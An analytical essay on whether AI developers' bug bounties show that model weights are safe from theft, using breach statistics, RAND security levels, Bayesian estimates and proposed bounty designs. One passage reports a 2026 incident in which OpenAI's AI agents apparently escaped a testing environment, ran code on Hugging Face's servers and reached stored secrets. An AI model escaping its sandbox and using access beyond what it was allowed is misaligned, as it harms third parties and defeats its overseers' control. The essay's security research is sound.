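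Exploits made up only 20 percent in Verizon's previous edition. Part of the rise may be because Verizon collected more data this time on large extortion and espionage campaigns. Mandiant's figure barely changed, from the 33 percent that Pesoli and colleagues report to 32 percent.

Many exploits use old flaws. Verizon examined 991 flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited. Attackers used nearly half of them almost every day, and about 80 percent of that group dated from before 2024. The median organisation took 43 days to patch a listed flaw completely. A developer can close this route by installing updates faster, without paying anyone to find new bugs.

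Zero-days are still important, especially for espionage. Kutscher estimates that attackers on average began exploiting a flaw seven days before its patch came out. Google counted 90 zero-days for 2025, and about half of those in enterprise products were in security and networking equipment. Charrier and colleagues attribute at least ten of the 90 to Chinese espionage groups, twice as many as in 2024. Just over half of the zero-days they linked to state espionage groups were in edge devices or security appliances.

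Third parties such as suppliers were involved in 48 percent of the breaches Verizon studied, up from 30 percent. This figure overlaps with the figure for exploits because Verizon counts a flaw in a vendor's product as third-party involvement. It also includes breaches in which attackers broke into a supplier that held the victim's data or used a supplier's connection to reach the victim. An AI developer's own bounty would rarely cover either kind of attack.

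### Why these samples miss skilled state operations

An attack enters Verizon's breach data only if it succeeds, somebody notices it and a contributor has a record of it. Verizon says that classified breaches are less likely to be in the sample and that many victims don't yet know they have been breached. State-affiliated groups appear in about 15 percent of the breaches in the data. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

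A difference in detection rates can distort the sample. Suppose 100 criminal groups and 20 state operations each break into one company, and the victims detect 90 percent of the criminal intrusions but only 10 percent of the state ones. The record would contain 90 criminal intrusions and two state intrusions. States would appear to be responsible for about 2 percent of intrusions, when they actually carried out about 17 percent.

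Mandiant's breakdown of intrusions by route can miss some of the best operations because they go undiscovered for so long. The median espionage intrusion in its 2025 investigations lasted 122 days before discovery, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment, remained for nearly 400 days in some cases. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so evidence of how the attackers got in is often gone by the time they are discovered. Mandiant's percentages cover only cases where it could identify the route, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. An intrusion that outlasts the logs may therefore be counted among Mandiant's investigations but left out of the breakdown by route.

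Google's count has a similar limit. All 90 zero-days now have patches, so the count leaves out any that attackers are still keeping secret. Charrier and colleagues think their figure of 14 for edge devices is probably too low, because most such devices can't run the software that would detect an attack. SecurityWeek reports that fewer than half of the 90 have been linked to a particular attacker.

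Better data could raise or lower the share of state attacks that a bounty could cover. Counting secret zero-days would raise it, while counting undiscovered wiretaps and recruited employees would lower it. AI developers are also unusual targets, because an attacker who can get into an ordinary company with a stolen password may need a more expensive method against a developer that protects its logins well.

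There is visible evidence that states use one of these routes, recruitment fraud. North Korean workers have obtained remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, a version of what RAND calls candidate placement. According to Verizon, Amazon said in 2025 that it had stopped more than 1,800 such attempts. Amazon noticed a 110-millisecond delay in the applicants' typing. A bounty hunter could not have found any of these people by testing Amazon's software.

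### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only weak evidence that none had occurred, because copying weights leaves the original in place, and a state that wants to use a model privately has good reason to keep the theft secret.

RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's language model appeared online in 2023, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. Meta had shared its weights with approved researchers, and Mistral's had gone to an early customer, so neither leak required a software exploit. The closest matches on RAND's list are access that the organisation had approved and a vendor with access to information.

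An incident in July 2026 came closer to a developer's internal systems. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI's AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company. That company was Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

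This matters because stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, can let an intruder into other systems, possibly including those that hold a model. It is not a known theft of weights, and the agents began inside a testing environment, which a bounty hunter would first have to break into. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the study of AI systems that attack their own infrastructure among the ten most cost-effective priorities in AI security.

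Gekker and colleagues do not include bounties in their ten most important priorities, which include sharing information about attacks, special hardware to hold the weights, and ways to audit AI companies. They also argue that states pose threats no company can handle alone. They based the ranking on the views of more than 20 experts, some of whom work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers. Bounties may be missing because they already exist and the experts were looking for new projects.

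### Bounties for the software around the weights

Several routes in RAND's list are at least partly covered, mainly because there are bounties for browsers, phones, clouds and other companies' products, but these bounties cover some products better than others.

| Product near the weights | Who rewards reports | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' browsers and phones | Google and Apple | Apple pays its top rewards only for attacks on its latest products |
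| Google's cloud | Google | The top reward excludes attacks that start with stolen credentials or an existing foothold |
| Hypervisors | Google for KVM, Microsoft for Hyper-V, the Pwn2Own contest for ESXi | Flaws that could form one step of an escape earn much less than a full escape |
| Linux kernel | Google, at times | Linux has no single maker to set a reward |
| Open-source libraries | Google, for supply-chain problems in its own projects | Google has paused rewards for other flaws in them, and the Internet Bug Bounty takes no new reports |
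| VPN gateways and firewalls | Pwn2Own excludes them | State espionage groups often attack these devices |
| Drivers for AI chips | No public program when RAND looked in 2024 | They run on the same machines as the weights |

The AI developer's own bounty does little to fill these gaps. Anthropic can choose to pay $100 for flaws that other companies fix, but that is far too little to attract someone who could find a serious flaw in a firewall or a chip driver.

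Browsers have some of the best-funded bounties and accounted for less than 10 percent of the zero-days in Google's count, a historic low. Charrier and colleagues think this shows that efforts to harden browsers are working, though attackers may also have become better at hiding. Bounties probably contributed, but so did Google's own engineers and changes to the browsers' design. Attackers have made more use of flaws in operating systems and enterprise products, so how much an AI developer benefits from safer browsers depends on how well it protects its other equipment.

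Attackers can also steal the vulnerability reports a product maker receives. By late 2025 a state-backed group had gained long-term access to the development systems of F5, whose BIG-IP equipment manages traffic on many company networks. According to Verizon, the group took source code and information about undisclosed vulnerabilities. An attacker with that information could exploit the flaws before F5's customers had a patch.

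## What can a reviewer conclude from a bounty's price and results?

An unclaimed bounty is good evidence of security only if capable people were free to attack the system and would have reported a success. These conditions are mostly unmet for model weights, so even a large unclaimed prize should barely change a reviewer's opinion of a developer's defences. A claimed bounty is stronger evidence, but only that the developer had a flaw and can now fix it. Developers could make both results more informative by redesigning their bounties and disclosing more about them.

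### Measuring security by the cost to break it

The best case for treating price as evidence comes from Schechter (2002), whose *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers already estimated what an adversary would have to spend to defeat a cipher. The company RSA also offered up to $200,000 to anyone who broke the keys its encryption used, which gave customers some reason to think that breaking them cost more than that.

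For ordinary software, the developer offers a fixed reward for every new vulnerability and fixes each one until the reports stop. Anyone who can find a flaw for less than the reward has a reason to look for one, and to report it rather than sell it to a criminal who offers less. Once the reports stop, the developer can claim that breaking its system costs at least as much as the reward. The developer can also find an upper limit on the cost of breaking a competitor's product by buying an exploit for it. If a tester sells one for $10,000, a criminal could have bought it for that price.

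A high fixed reward would make the developer overpay for easy bugs, so Schechter suggested starting low and raising the reward over time. Testers can't wait long for a higher reward, because somebody else may report the same bug first. In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) analysed this as an auction in which the price climbs until a seller accepts it. In Ozment's example, a reward that starts at $250 reaches $1,018 after 32 days without a report, and the company advertises that figure to its customers.

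Offering a $1 million reward might also be evidence that a developer's system is strong, provided that developers with weak systems would expect to pay the reward and so avoid offering it. If hunters have a 60 percent chance of claiming the reward from a developer with a weak system, the offer costs that developer $600,000 on average. If strict rules and a shortage of skilled hunters reduce the chance to 10 percent, the average cost is $100,000, which a large AI company could regard as cheap publicity. Ruohonen and Allodi (2018), in *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, similarly note that joining a well-known bounty platform signals that a company takes security seriously, "regardless whether this is actually true".

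### Where the measure fails for model weights

Schechter designed the measure for packaged software, which a tester can take home and attack. An AI developer's defences are different in most of the ways that matter:

| Condition | Packaged software | Protection of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can examine the whole system | Mostly, since they can take their own copy apart | No, because outsiders can't reach most internal systems |
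| Every kind of break-in earns a reward | Mostly | No, because the rules exclude bribery, deception and physical entry |
| Reporting a flaw pays better than any other use of it | Only if the flaw is worth less than the reward | Probably for most independent researchers, but not for people who work for a foreign state |
| Finders trust the developer to pay | Varies | Varies |
| An attacker can't spread the cost over many targets | Often false | False for states that reuse exploits |
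| The system stays the same after reports stop | Until the next release | Rarely, because AI developers keep changing their systems |

Even if all these conditions hold, the size of the reward is a problem. Ozment explains that an unclaimed reward shows a product is safe only for information whose total value across all customers is no more than the reward. Gemini Ultra's reported training cost was about 2,000 times OpenAI's base maximum reward. A developer offering a reward as large as that training cost would have to be willing to pay it for every qualifying flaw.

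Ozment adds that a smaller reward may be enough if attackers struggle to turn what they steal into money. That could apply to a criminal who would have to find a buyer for stolen weights, but it doesn't apply to a state that wants to run the model itself.

Trust is a problem for any bounty whose owner judges the claims. Wachs (2022) notes in *Making Markets for Information Security* that a company can tell a hunter it already knew about the flaw, or pay less than the flaw is worth. The hunter usually can't check. A hunter who expects this may not look for flaws, leaving the prize unclaimed for a reason unrelated to security.

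The cost of breaking into a system is also only part of its risk. In *Economics of Software Security*, Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005) distinguish between a system's strength and its risk. Rewards can help measure strength, but risk also depends on how many adversaries the system has and what they stand to gain. If two companies each cost $1 million to break into and only one has a frontier model, that one is much more likely to have an adversary willing to pay.

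Schechter answered critics who imagine an all-powerful attacker by saying that "Omnipotent adversaries don't break into systems, people do." On this view, the only reliable test of a system's security is to invite anyone with talent to try to break in. That is persuasive for a browser, but no AI developer can safely invite everyone with talent to attack its internal network, and some of the most talented people already work for the attackers.

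### Markets that pay people who find nothing

Other markets might produce better evidence than bounties. The researcher Rainer Böhme compared five kinds: public bug challenges, brokers who share flaws with paying subscribers, bug auctions, exploit derivatives and cyber-insurance. According to Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006), he found derivatives and insurance acceptable and thought derivatives gave a more timely indication of security. He presented the comparison as a starting point for discussion.

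An exploit derivative is a bet on whether somebody will find a flaw. In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore describe contracts issued in pairs, where one pays if somebody finds a vulnerability in a program by a certain date and the other pays if nobody does. If a contract that pays $100 when a flaw is found trades at $10, the price implies a roughly 10 percent chance that somebody will find one by that date.

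In an example from the security blogger sirdarckcat, Mallory reviews a WordPress plugin, finds no flaws, and offers to pay $100 if one appears within a year, in return for $10 now. Eve has already fixed many bugs in the plugin and is more confident, so she offers the same payout for $5. The price falls as people with better information enter the market.

A skilled hunter who searches for three months and finds nothing earns no bounty and usually has no reason to tell anyone, so a reviewer can't know whether an unclaimed bounty followed a thorough search or no search. A derivatives market would solve this problem by paying that hunter for betting that the software is sound, and the bet would move the market price.

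Derivatives would probably work badly for model weights, however. Settling the bets requires a public event, and a state that had stolen the weights would keep quiet. The price would therefore reflect the chance that somebody publishes a flaw, which could be far lower than the chance of a theft. Outsiders who can't see the developer's code would also have little to base their bets on, while an employee could bet on a flaw they knew about or had planted. Derivatives look more useful for software that many people can examine, such as the browsers and hypervisors AI developers use.

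Insurance has a different advantage, because underwriters often send experts who can examine parts of a client's systems and management that a bounty hunter never sees. But insurers learn to price risks from past losses, and there is no confirmed public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. A premium would also reflect only the losses the developer had insured, which might exclude most of the harm somebody did with a stolen model.

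### How much an unclaimed prize should change a reviewer's mind

Suppose a reviewer is unsure whether a developer's system is strong, meaning that a particular attacker could not steal the weights, or weak. Let p be the reviewer's initial probability that it is strong. Let q be the chance that, if the system were weak, hunters would have broken it and reported how. If nobody can claim the prize from a strong system, the probability that a system with an unclaimed prize is strong is

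p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))

If the reviewer starts with even odds, this simplifies to 1 / (2 − q). An unclaimed prize then leaves the probability that the system is strong at 50 percent when q is 0 and raises it to 100 percent when q is 1.

Three factors make up q in this example. The weakness has to be in scope, somebody with enough skill has to look for it and find it, and that person has to report it. If the chances are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, q is only 0.1, and an unclaimed prize moves the reviewer from 50 percent to about 53 percent. If q were 0.6, it would move the reviewer to about 71 percent. The figures are illustrative, but they show which changes to a bounty make the most difference:

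| Bounty | Scope | Skill | Reporting | q | Probability that the system is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Wider scope, same reward | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 55% |
| Higher reward, same scope | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 57% |
| Wider scope and higher reward | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Perfect skill and reporting, same scope | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 67% |
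| High on all three | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 71% |

Raising the reward helps only if it attracts more skilled researchers or makes them more likely to report what they find. Google's 2024 increase is some evidence that money improves skill, but almost no evidence about its effect on reporting. A larger reward doesn't bring excluded routes into scope, so if half of all weaknesses are out of scope, the reviewer's confidence can never exceed 67 percent, whatever the developer offers.

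Other ways of improving q may be cheaper. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes the company's work with researchers from MIT and Harvard, concluded that price alone does not control the market for vulnerabilities. It found that encouraging better tools for finding flaws was a more efficient way to reduce attackers' stockpiles. HackerOne sells bounty services, so it had no obvious commercial reason to play down rewards.

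The answer also depends on the attacker. A lone professional would use flaws that many bounty hunters could find, while a top-priority state operation might use one that almost none of them could. If the skill factor for that operation is 0.05 instead of 0.4, q falls to 0.0125, and the unclaimed prize raises the reviewer's confidence only from 50 percent to 50.3 percent. Starting at 50 percent would be generous for such an attacker, since RAND said in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5. A reviewer who started at 10 percent would rise only to about 11 percent with q at 0.1, and to 22 percent with q at 0.6.

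Waiting longer for a claim adds limited evidence that a system is secure, because a weakness that is out of scope this year will probably be out of scope next year too. If hunters had an independent 10 percent chance each year of breaking a weak system, a reviewer who started out 50 percent confident that the system was secure would be 74 percent confident after ten years without a claim. If half of all weaknesses are instead permanently out of scope, and hunters have a 20 percent chance each year of finding and reporting each of the others, the same ten years raise the reviewer's confidence only to 64 percent. An AI developer will also have replaced much of its system by then.

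Apple's two well-known unclaimed prizes differ in this respect. Anyone can buy a Mac and try to bypass Gatekeeper, which has been in Apple's program since 2020, so q may be fairly high. A hunter who wants broad access to iCloud has to attack Apple's own servers under Apple's rules, so the lack of a successful attack is weaker evidence. iCloud is the closer comparison with an AI developer's weights. Apple raised both rewards to attract more research, which suggests it did not regard the lack of claims as proof of security.

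### What a claimed reward shows

A claimed reward shows that the system had a flaw and that at least one person could find it for less than they expected to earn. The reward is therefore an upper limit on the cost of breaking the system before the fix, and the true cost may be much lower. For example, XBOW's $250,000 Chrome exploit chain cost about $40,000 in AI charges, not counting earlier work.

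Black-market sales are similar evidence. Financial Cryptography quotes a Kaspersky analyst who believed that Russian hacking groups sold an exploit for a flaw in how Windows displayed certain images for $4,000 in December 2005. Any criminal with $4,000 could then attack Windows computers. The price doesn't show how much the flaw cost to find, because the groups could sell copies to many buyers.

A reviewer may have reason to think worse of a system after a flaw is reported and fixed, even though the fix made the system safer. Suppose a careful developer's system has two serious flaws, a careless developer's has 20, and hunters have a 5 percent chance of reporting each flaw in a year. The careful developer has about a 10 percent chance of receiving at least one report, and the careless one has about a 64 percent chance. A reviewer who initially thought the developer was equally likely to be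 careful or careless, and then learned only that somebody had claimed a reward, should put the chance of carelessness at about 87 percent. If the developer is careless, 19 flaws probably remain after the fix.

This calculation assumes that both systems get the same attention, which is rarely true. A developer that pays well and lets hunters examine more of its system will receive more reports, so a reviewer who only counted reports would penalise it for looking. Ozment describes a company that pays for four vulnerabilities and fixes them. A competitor with no such program then boasts that nobody has found any in its own product, and customers switch to the competitor. The reviewer needs to know how hard people searched as well as what they found.

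The kind of flaw reported also affects what a reviewer can conclude. A report about a spelling mistake in a permissions file could lead the developer to dozens of similar errors, while a report about an unusual hardware fault might lead to no others. A good developer looks for related flaws after each serious report. Repeated reports of the same kind of mistake from several hunters over two years are stronger evidence of a problem than the same number of reports of unrelated flaws.

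### Bounties that would be better evidence

Apple's target flags, the markers that researchers capture to demonstrate an attack, improve the reporting factor. Capturing a flag proves a particular ability, such as reading and writing any part of memory, and each flag corresponds to a reward. Software can verify the capture, so researchers and Apple have less room to argue over severity.

An AI developer would have to build such flags into its own systems and keep them working as those systems change. Hunters might then concentrate on places with flags and neglect the rest. Apple's practice of paying before it has a fix also has a drawback. Ozment warns that a finder can report a flaw, collect the reward and then sell the flaw to somebody who needs it for only a few days, and suggests withholding part of the reward if attackers use the flaw before the patch is ready. A company that pays in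 full at once gives up that protection.

A decoy file would test more of the route to the weights. The developer could fill a file with random numbers, make it as large as a real model and store it behind the same encryption, access controls and monitoring. A hunter who retrieved a secret from the file would win the prize. sirdarckcat suggests a simple version for settling bets, in which attackers try to reach flags on a machine set up in advance. Google Cloud's top prize already works similarly.

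Unlike an ordinary bounty, a decoy prize would let hunters continue after their first success, so it could test whether the developer's internal defences stop an intruder. Asking for a large part of the file instead of one short secret would also test the limits on outgoing data. But the developer would have to let strangers move around near its most valuable asset. A spy could pose as a hunter, and an honest hunter could expose customers' data or interrupt a training run.

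Putting the decoy in a separate copy of the system would be much safer but less realistic. Engineers work with the real weights and servers read them all day, and an attacker could get in through either. A decoy that nobody uses would have fewer weaknesses, so a reviewer who treated it as equivalent to the real weights would overestimate how secure they are.

A private program that gives selected hunters the source code would improve scope and skill. Hunters could find flaws in internal services that they can't see from outside, and would waste less time guessing how those services work. Apple does something similar by lending special iPhones to researchers with a proven record. The AI developer would have to pay hunters for their time, since few experts will spend months learning a private system for a small chance of a prize. A foreign agency could also recruit or hack anyone who has the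 code, and the members of a small group may all miss the same flaws.

A developer could also base rewards on what an attack achieves, whatever route it takes, as Apple does for its top rewards. An AI developer could offer one large prize for copying the decoy by any technical means the rules allow. This would cover routes the developer had not thought of, which a list of eligible flaws can't do. But the prize would favour complete attacks, so the developer would still need to pay well for single flaws or risk losing them to brokers.

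A very large prize makes cheating more tempting. Ozment notes that an employee could plant a flaw, have a partner outside the company report it and share the reward. The developer could respond with contract penalties and sting operations, but Ozment doubts that these would eliminate the risk. Anderson and Moore report a broader criticism, that paying for flaws may draw more people into the search and so increase the number found. Bounties are meant to do this, but some of those people may not report what they find.

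An independent judge would make all of these designs more credible. In Schechter's market, a trusted third party verifies each flaw, ranks its severity and pays the tester, who can stay anonymous. Ozment would also have the third party hold the prize money in advance, so that the developer could not quietly end the program when it became expensive. The judge would know less about the system than the developer, so it would probably have to require a working exploit with every report, which means more work for the tester.

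If these changes together raised scope to 0.8, skill to 0.7 and reporting to 0.9, q would be about 0.5. A reviewer who started with even odds would then be about 67 percent confident that the system is not weak if the prize went unclaimed. That is much better evidence than today's bounties provide, but there would still be a one-in-three chance that the system is weak.

### Where RAND puts bounties

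RAND lists bug bounties among its recommendations for SL2, the level meant to stop a capable professional making a moderate effort. Each higher level includes the recommendations for the levels below it, so a developer at SL5 would still have a bounty. But RAND recommends much more demanding tests as the attackers get stronger.

| Level | Tests RAND adds | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|
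| SL1 | The developer's own review, at least once a year | Not specified |
| SL2 | Bug bounties and mandatory outside reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Continuous penetration testing, including of buildings; an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to code; tests of insider threats | Two |
| SL4 | The developer's own ability to discover zero-days; automated and manual attempts to copy the weights out; continuous attacks on the software that gives access to the weights | Four |
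| SL5 | A proactive search for crucial vulnerabilities, such as zero-days | Eight |

A reviewer can therefore count a bounty as one sign that a developer meets SL2, and the lack of a bounty as a sign that it may not meet even SL2. RAND does not count insiders among the attackers SL2 is meant to stop, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

From SL3 upward, RAND expects a developer to assume that attackers have zero-days it doesn't know about. RAND quotes Mark Dowd, who says that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and finding a bug there is a detail. The main defence is to reduce the amount of software and the number of people that can reach the weights, and to add layers so that one flaw isn't enough to steal them. A bounty can help find mistakes in what remains, but it can't show whether the developer has made those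 reductions.

RAND's experts mostly agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The measures for the higher levels are therefore informed suggestions, and following all of them doesn't guarantee protection.

### What a developer should disclose

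A bounty's maximum reward is the figure that developers publish most readily, and it is one of the least useful to a reviewer. To estimate q and judge the reports, the reviewer would need the following:

- **Scope:** which systems between the internet and the weights hunters may test, how far they may go, and what the rules exclude.
- **Effort:** how many people spent serious time on those systems, roughly how many hours they spent, and how many had found comparable flaws elsewhere. Registered users are a poor substitute, since Ruohonen and Allodi found that a few people made most of the reports on the platform they studied.
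- **Payments:** the median and highest rewards for flaws on a route to the weights, separate from rewards for jailbreaks and website bugs.
- **Reports:** how many submissions were valid, how many the developer rejected or downgraded, and how many it said it already knew about.
- **Depth:** how close hunters got to the weights or a decoy, and whether the developer's monitoring noticed them.
- **Speed:** how long the developer took to respond, and how long to install a fix on every affected machine. For comparison, RAND's SL2 benchmark gives production systems 21 days to install security updates.
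- **Internal results:** how many serious flaws the developer's own staff and AI tools found in the same systems over the same period.

The overlap between hunters' reports and internal results would be especially valuable, because it gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and then checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose the developer's staff find 40 serious flaws, hunters independently find 30, and ten are on both lists. Hunters found a quarter of the flaws that staff found. If they also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 120. The two groups together have found 60, so about 60 remain undiscovered.

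That estimate is probably too low, because both groups are more likely to find the easy flaws. It also requires an honest count of the flaws the developer already knew about, so an outside judge should check when staff first recorded each one. This check would also reassure hunters who suspect a developer of claiming prior knowledge to avoid paying.

A developer could measure q more directly by planting realistic flaws in an isolated copy of its system and counting how many the hunters report. It would have to pay for planted flaws as if they were real. If hunters reported six out of ten, the best estimate of q for flaws of that kind would be 0.6, but with so few flaws the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.26 and 0.88. The test would also provide little evidence about attacks that nobody at the company had thought of.

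Some of these figures could help an attacker, particularly details of what hunters reached and how long fixes took. RAND accepts that AI companies can't responsibly publish everything about their security. A developer could publish totals and give the details to a regulator or an independent assessor under a confidentiality agreement. It should agree on the list of figures before the period begins. Otherwise it could choose whichever figures looked best, such as unclaimed prizes in a good year and fixed bugs in a bad one.
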